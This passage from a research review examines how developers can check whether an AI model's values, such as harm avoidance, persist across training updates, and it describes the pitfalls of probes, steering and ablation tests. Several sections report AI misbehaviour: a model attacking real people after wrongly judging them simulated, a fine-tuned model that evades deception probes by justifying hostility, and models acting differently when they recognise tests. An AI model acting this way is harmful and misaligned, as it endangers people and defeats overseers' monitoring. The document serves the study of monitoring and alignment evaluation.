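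The studies' results may differ partly because of their tasks and partly because of the strength of the steering. Xun's standard push had a fixed length of 1, while the other study's grew with the activations. But Xun reports that stronger pushes also had little effect in the 43 combinations. A developer who wants to compare steering effects across checkpoints still has to decide whether to keep the push at a fixed length or scale it with the activations.

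### Removal effects across updates

No study appears to have tracked the effect of removing a value-like concept, such as harm or honesty, across updates while also tracking a reading of that concept and the model's behaviour. The closest published work removes a refusal direction, which reflects the model's decision to refuse more than the harm that prompted it.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to write code, summarise German news and answer science questions, in that order. After each task they refitted the refusal direction, deleted it, and counted refusals on 60 harmful requests that they had not used to find the direction. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods that also used 500 safety examples. One trained the model to imitate example answers, most of which were refusals. Another trained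 it to match the original model's output scores on those examples.

The results for Llama after all three tasks are below. E is the refusal rate multiplied by the share of refusals that the removal eliminated.

| Training | Similarity to the original direction | Refusals | Share eliminated | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.000 | 97% | 69% | 67 points |
| Tasks only | 0.891 | 64% | 65% | 42 points |
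| Tasks and example answers | 0.827 | 100% | 6% | 6 points |
| Tasks and matching the original scores | 0.995 | 98% | 71% | 70 points |

Training on example answers produced almost the same pattern as the worked example. The model refused at least as often as before, and the refitted direction still separated harmful from harmless requests, but deleting it now had little effect. The change was already present after the first task and recurred in three runs with different random seeds. With only 60 requests, the sampling error is roughly ±14 points, which is too small to explain a fall of 61 points.

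Training on the tasks alone made the model refuse less often, but its remaining refusals depended on the direction about as much as before.

The low removal effect doesn't show what the refusals came to depend on. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that another direction or another layer might account for them. Refusal may also have become less selective. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original Llama refused 4.8%, and the version trained on example answers refused 24.9%. The version trained to match the original scores, whose removal effect had hardly changed, refused 4.5%. Example refusals may have taught the model to react to how a request looks, though the study did not test this.

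The results for Mistral were less clear. Training on example answers raised refusals from 72% to 99%, while E fell from about 30 points to 19. After training on the tasks alone, Mistral refused only 15% of the requests, and deleting the direction raised refusals by about 4 points. As a share of refusals, that effect is −29%, which sounds much larger, so a developer should also report the effect in points.

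Removing a direction can also have a larger effect after further training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared the published training stages of OLMo 2 1B. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the model refused nearly all harmful requests, and its refusal direction stayed closely aligned with the final one. Yet deleting the direction reduced refusals much less at the supervised fine-tuning stage than at later stages. Because the stages differ in data and objectives, the comparison can't show which part of the training caused the increase.

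Two steering studies found similar changes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the direction for recognising a test stayed almost identical after supervised fine-tuning, but steering with it had a larger effect at each later stage. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) comes closer to testing a value because it steers models towards or away from honesty. Its score for steering success in OLMo 3 7B fell from 1.8 to 0.3 over the stages that produce the ordinary assistant. In the branch trained for reasoning, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. All of these scores are low, and they measure how easily someone can steer the model, not how much honesty guides it without steering.

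## What causal tests can miss

Causal tests measure influence more directly than probes do, but they require altering the model, and the rest of the network may respond to the change. If later layers make up for a deleted harm signal, refusals barely fall, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the signal has little influence on them.

### Compensation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) documented this kind of response in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport somebody plays. Then they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer raised the score of the model's original answer by more than it had before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the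 replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) found similar repair on ordinary text after removing single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

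Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, the step in which the model rescales its final vector before computing token scores. Suppose this vector is (6, 8), with length 10, and its first entry favours refusal. Dividing by the length turns the first entry into 0.6. If a removal cuts the second entry to 2.5, the length falls to 6.5 and the normalised first entry rises to 0.92, although no other layer has responded.

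Deleting the concept at every layer prevents later layers from recovering it from copies. This can make a large difference, as it did for the refusal direction that Che and Li tested. Networks can also compensate under interchange, which has been suggested as a remedy because an activation copied from a real input leaves nothing missing to compensate for. McGrath and colleagues used outputs from real prompts as replacements, and the network still compensated.

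Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer an explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect of a statement's truth on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' signal by a dose λ. A dose of 1 leaves the signal alone, and −1 swaps in its value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two. The contribution of another component to the correct verdict was then roughly

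contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. It pulls against the main neurons more strongly when their signal is strong, so weakening the signal also weakens the pull. Of 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 52 were counterweights and 16 pushed in the same direction as the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, which suggests that the components were responding in proportion all along and did not switch on after a removal.

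Compensation by other parts of a model doesn't always make a removal test wrong. Suppose the harm signal adds 10 points to a refusal score but also drives a counterweight that subtracts 7. Removing the signal lowers the score by 3, which is the signal's net effect in normal operation. Now suppose that instead of a counterweight there is a backup that adds 7 points whenever the signal disappears. Removal again lowers the score by 3, although the signal had been contributing all 10. Weakening the signal in steps can help tell these cases apart, because a counterweight responds gradually, while a backup of this kind responds suddenly.

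The standard removal formula, which sets the activation's component along the harm direction to zero, can also deliver different doses at different checkpoints. Suppose the component is 6 on a harmful request and 2 on its harmless partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the component to zero is then a dose of −2, because zero is twice as far from the midpoint as the harmless value is. If an update raised both values by 4, the same removal would be a dose of −4, and the removal effect E could rise even though the gap between harmful and harmless requests had not changed. Setting the component to its value on the harmless partner would keep the dose at −1 for every checkpoint.

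Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, at a single answer token, and picked components whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth. The relation was also linear only for doses between −1 and 1. True backups may therefore still exist elsewhere.

### Unnatural activations

Researchers often steer with large vectors because small ones have effects that are hard to see. For example, in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how a model represents the characters it plays, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered features at twice their highest observed activity to make the changes in the model's text readable.

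In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how far strong steering can take a model from normal. Their prompts contained ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. A scrambled version of each prompt paired the words with the wrong answers. They built a steering vector from the model's activity on intact prompts and added it while the model processed a scrambled one. For comparison, they copied the intact prompt's activations into the scrambled prompt's final token at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives each intervention's effect as a share of the effect of copying.

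| Intervention on the scrambled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Intact prompt's activation, copied at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Four other directions, as long as the full vector | 18% to 67% | −32% to 9% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They produced the right answer without recreating the activation that an intact prompt would have produced at that layer. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the one built for the task being tested.

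The researchers chose settings where steering worked well and tested only one layer in each model. If the natural state is spread over several layers, as it may be, no change at a single layer could recreate it. But these results, like Che and Li's, show that a strong steering effect is poor evidence of influence in normal operation.

Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that passes a more demanding test. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the current state after each one. Then they changed part of that state in the activations but left the written text alone. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. Equally complex edits in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

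A developer could apply the same idea to values. If adding the harm direction makes a model treat a request as harmful, the effect should depend on what the user asks. The model should decline to carry out the request, but if asked how dangerous the request is, it should answer with a high rating. A direction that only pushes towards refusal would make the model refuse in both cases. Zhao and colleagues ran a simple version of this test when they compared the harmfulness and refusal directions.

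### Dormant pathways

An interchange test can take effect through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate, even when the values it copies are of natural size. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen, and a toy model illustrates it.

Suppose a model refuses every request that mentions passwords and never refuses a request because it is harmful. Its activations contain two entries that play no part in this rule. The first is 4 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on every ordinary request, but the model would refuse if it exceeded 1.

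A developer runs an interchange along the direction halfway between the two entries, u = (1, 1)/√2. Copying the value from a harmful request, (4, 0), into a harmless one, (0, 0), produces (2, 2). The second entry is now above 1, so the model refuses. The developer wrongly concludes that harm causes refusals in this model.

The paper proposes two checks. The first repeats the interchange using only the part of the direction that later layers read. In the toy model this is the second entry, which is 0 on both requests, so the repeated interchange has no effect, which reveals the error. The second compares how much each part of the direction varies across ordinary examples, since a dormant part hardly varies.

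Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. Critics of the 2023 paper replied that a model's real encoding of a concept may include a component that later layers ignore, so finding one doesn't by itself make a result false. This seems right, but the developer still has to rule out that the rest of the direction is dormant.

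### Searches that find too much

An automated search might find the halfway direction in the toy model, even though nobody would choose it by hand. In many interchange tests, researchers train a mapping that rewrites the activation as a new set of variables, one of which is supposed to represent the concept. Training adjusts the mapping until swapping that variable between inputs changes the output as expected.

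*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can make any network fit any account of what it computes if they place no restrictions on the mapping. In its experiments, the fit was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. A flexible enough mapping can in effect do the computation itself, much as a powerful probe can memorise the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

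Allowing only linear mappings and testing mappings on new cases both help, but neither is sufficient. The unrestricted mappings in that paper also worked on test data not used in training, and Sutter and colleagues found misleading results with linear mappings.

Sutter and colleagues invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is" but "the woman are"). In Pythia 1B, a linear search still found a variable that seemed to implement the rule. Swapping it between sentences with male and female subjects switched the verb between singular and plural. The model had one direction that separated the genders and another that controlled the verb, and the mapping learned in the search had connected them.

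Sutter and colleagues' second example could mislead more easily than the first. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens, and an earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that language models might do the same. The researchers' search found a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that behaved like this carried digit when swapped. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need them to add. They treat this as strong evidence rather than proof, because the model may have compensated for the deletion, which could hide some of the loss.

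A search can also exaggerate a real influence. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared copying one learned part of an activation with copying the whole activation at the same place. On one published benchmark, the median score for the learned part was two to three times that for the whole, though one might expect the whole to have at least as large an effect.

One part can have a larger effect than the whole because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole changes a score by 1 and one part changes it by 3, the rest must change it by about −2. A search that rewards larger effects will select the part that gives 3 and leave out the part that opposes it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the search to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

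A developer who runs a new search at every checkpoint could therefore record a rise in harm's influence only because the latest search found a more extreme direction. Copying the whole activation involves no search, so reporting its effect as well gives readers a fixed reference. A direction computed from differences between averages mostly avoids the problem because nobody selects it for its effect, but it can still mix harm with properties that accompany it. Any search should have controls, such as a network with random weights and a made-up rule like the one about gender, because success on harm means little if the search also succeeds on these.

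### Situations outside the test battery

A causal test can be accurate for every request in the battery and still reveal little about other situations. Suppose harm decides the outcome in all 400 requests. If these were a random sample of the situations in which the value ought to matter, the developer could be 95% confident that the value lapses in less than about 0.75% of them. A model that meets a million such situations a day could still have up to about 7,500 lapses daily.

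Test batteries are rarely random samples. If none of the 400 requests involves harm to a company, the results can't show how often the model ignores that kind of harm. Measuring how much harm influences the model's decisions also doesn't show whether an unmonitored consideration now outweighs it, so the developer has to compare the decisions as well.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is a serious example of a gap between what a model recognises and what it does. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software or services they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its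 targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

Direct questions about harm would not have predicted these attacks. Requests typed into a chat window might not have predicted them either, because the failures occurred while the model was working on a task of its own. Developers can reduce such gaps by drawing test situations from records of real use, varying who would be harmed and what the model is trying to achieve, and holding back some kinds of situation for a final check. These measures make surprises less likely only in the kinds of situation that somebody has recorded or imagined.

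### Sincere changes of value

Monitoring the wrong concept can be as serious a mistake as testing the wrong situations. Deception probes rely on the assumption that a model with bad values will internally represent a conflict between what it does and what it presents as good. Haralambiev (2026) questions this assumption in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*.

Haralambiev trained two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, to be hostile to users who asked about one everyday topic. One version learned only the hostile reply, while the other also learned to justify the hostility in writing as a way to protect users. The two versions were hostile on 97% and 95% of questions about the topic, respectively. A probe for deceptive intent, averaged over a group of middle layers, flagged the first version 96% of the time and the second only 21%.

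The probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in slightly earlier ones, so it was already a poor detector. A second probe, which read activations just after the justification, always caught the first version and never the second. But when Haralambiev supplied hand-written text, including a justification with the same meaning, the probe caught both versions every time. The evasion therefore depended on the second version's particular wording. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of a changed belief than the paper's title suggests.

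The paper also proves that efficient probes can't predict some kinds of misbehaviour. If the conditions that trigger the misbehaviour are as unpredictable as the output of certain cryptographic functions, then under standard assumptions no efficient method can predict them much better than chance. It's unclear whether ordinary training ever produces such conditions. The theorem doesn't explain the experiment, because its trigger was a topic that a simple probe could recognise.

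The conceptual problem remains even if this evidence is limited. A model that had come to classify hostility as protection would not be deceiving anyone, so a probe would find no deception and deleting a deception direction would change nothing. Removing the model's concept of harm might even have a strong effect on its behavior, because the model would be acting to prevent what it now represented as harm. The concept would still govern its decisions but would apply to different things. To catch this, the developer would have to check which actions the model classifies as harmful across many topics and compare the results with those from the version they approved.

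### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also treat a test differently from ordinary use. If it concludes that the people in a task are simulated, as Mythos 5 often did, it may give less weight to harming them. It may also behave better than usual because it suspects it is being checked. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

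Considering that a situation might be a test doesn't mean acting differently because of it. But if the model does act differently, the removal effect measured on the battery will be an average of two quantities. Suppose that removing harm lowers refusals by 75 points when the model suspects a test and by 15 points when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of the battery's cases, the developer measures

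0.95 × 75 + 0.05 × 15 = 72 points.

If the model suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations, the effect in actual use is 18 points. Comparing checkpoints doesn't remove the problem. If the previous version had suspected a test only half the time, its measured effect would have been 45 points. Harm's influence would then seem to have grown, even though the update only made the model better at recognising tests.

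A developer could separately analyse the cases in which the model didn't mention a test. If the model mentioned a test in 95% of 400 requests, only 20 such cases would remain, and a refusal rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. These cases may also differ from the rest in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A better approach is to run the removal test on copies of real conversations, with permission, because these contain fewer signs of a test. Steering the model against recognizing a test is another option, similar to what Anthropic did with grader awareness in Mythos 5. But this would add a second intervention to the removal test, and either one might push the activations outside their normal range.

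Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. The model's reason for thinking so may be invalid, as it often was for Mythos 5, and the same reasoning could recur when the people involved are real. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is less informative, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would behave the same way.

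### What a monitoring report could claim

These limits affect some claims more than others, so a developer who publishes monitoring results should specify which claim they are meant to support. The table lists the claims in order of how much they imply about a value, starting with the least.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The concept is still decodable. | A refitted probe separates new examples and does much better than a probe on a control task. |
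| The encoding is unchanged. | A frozen probe also gives the same average scores and the same rate of alarms at a fixed threshold. |
| The concept can still affect behaviour. | Steering at natural strength has a larger effect than other directions of the same length, and the effect suits the question. |
| The concept has the same influence on the battery. | Removal and interchange effects, measured at a fixed dose, pass equivalence tests with margins chosen in advance. |
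| The value has persisted on the battery. | The influence is unchanged, and so are the decisions on close calls, including those where other considerations compete with the value. |
| The value has persisted in ordinary use. | The same results hold in a representative sample of real situations that the model does not treat as tests. |
| The value persists in general. | The results for ordinary use hold, and a well-tested explanation of the model's decisions gives reason to expect the same in new situations. |

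A stronger claim doesn't always include every weaker one. For example, a value can persist even though its encoding has changed.

Extending a result from the test battery to ordinary use mainly requires better sampling, which takes a lot of resources but is possible. The most general claim covers situations that nobody has yet encountered, so testing alone can't establish it. To support that claim, a developer would need to explain how the model gets from recognising harm to deciding what to do, and why that process should work the same way in unfamiliar circumstances. The explanation would then have to predict the model's choices correctly in kinds of situation that the developer hadn't used to form it.
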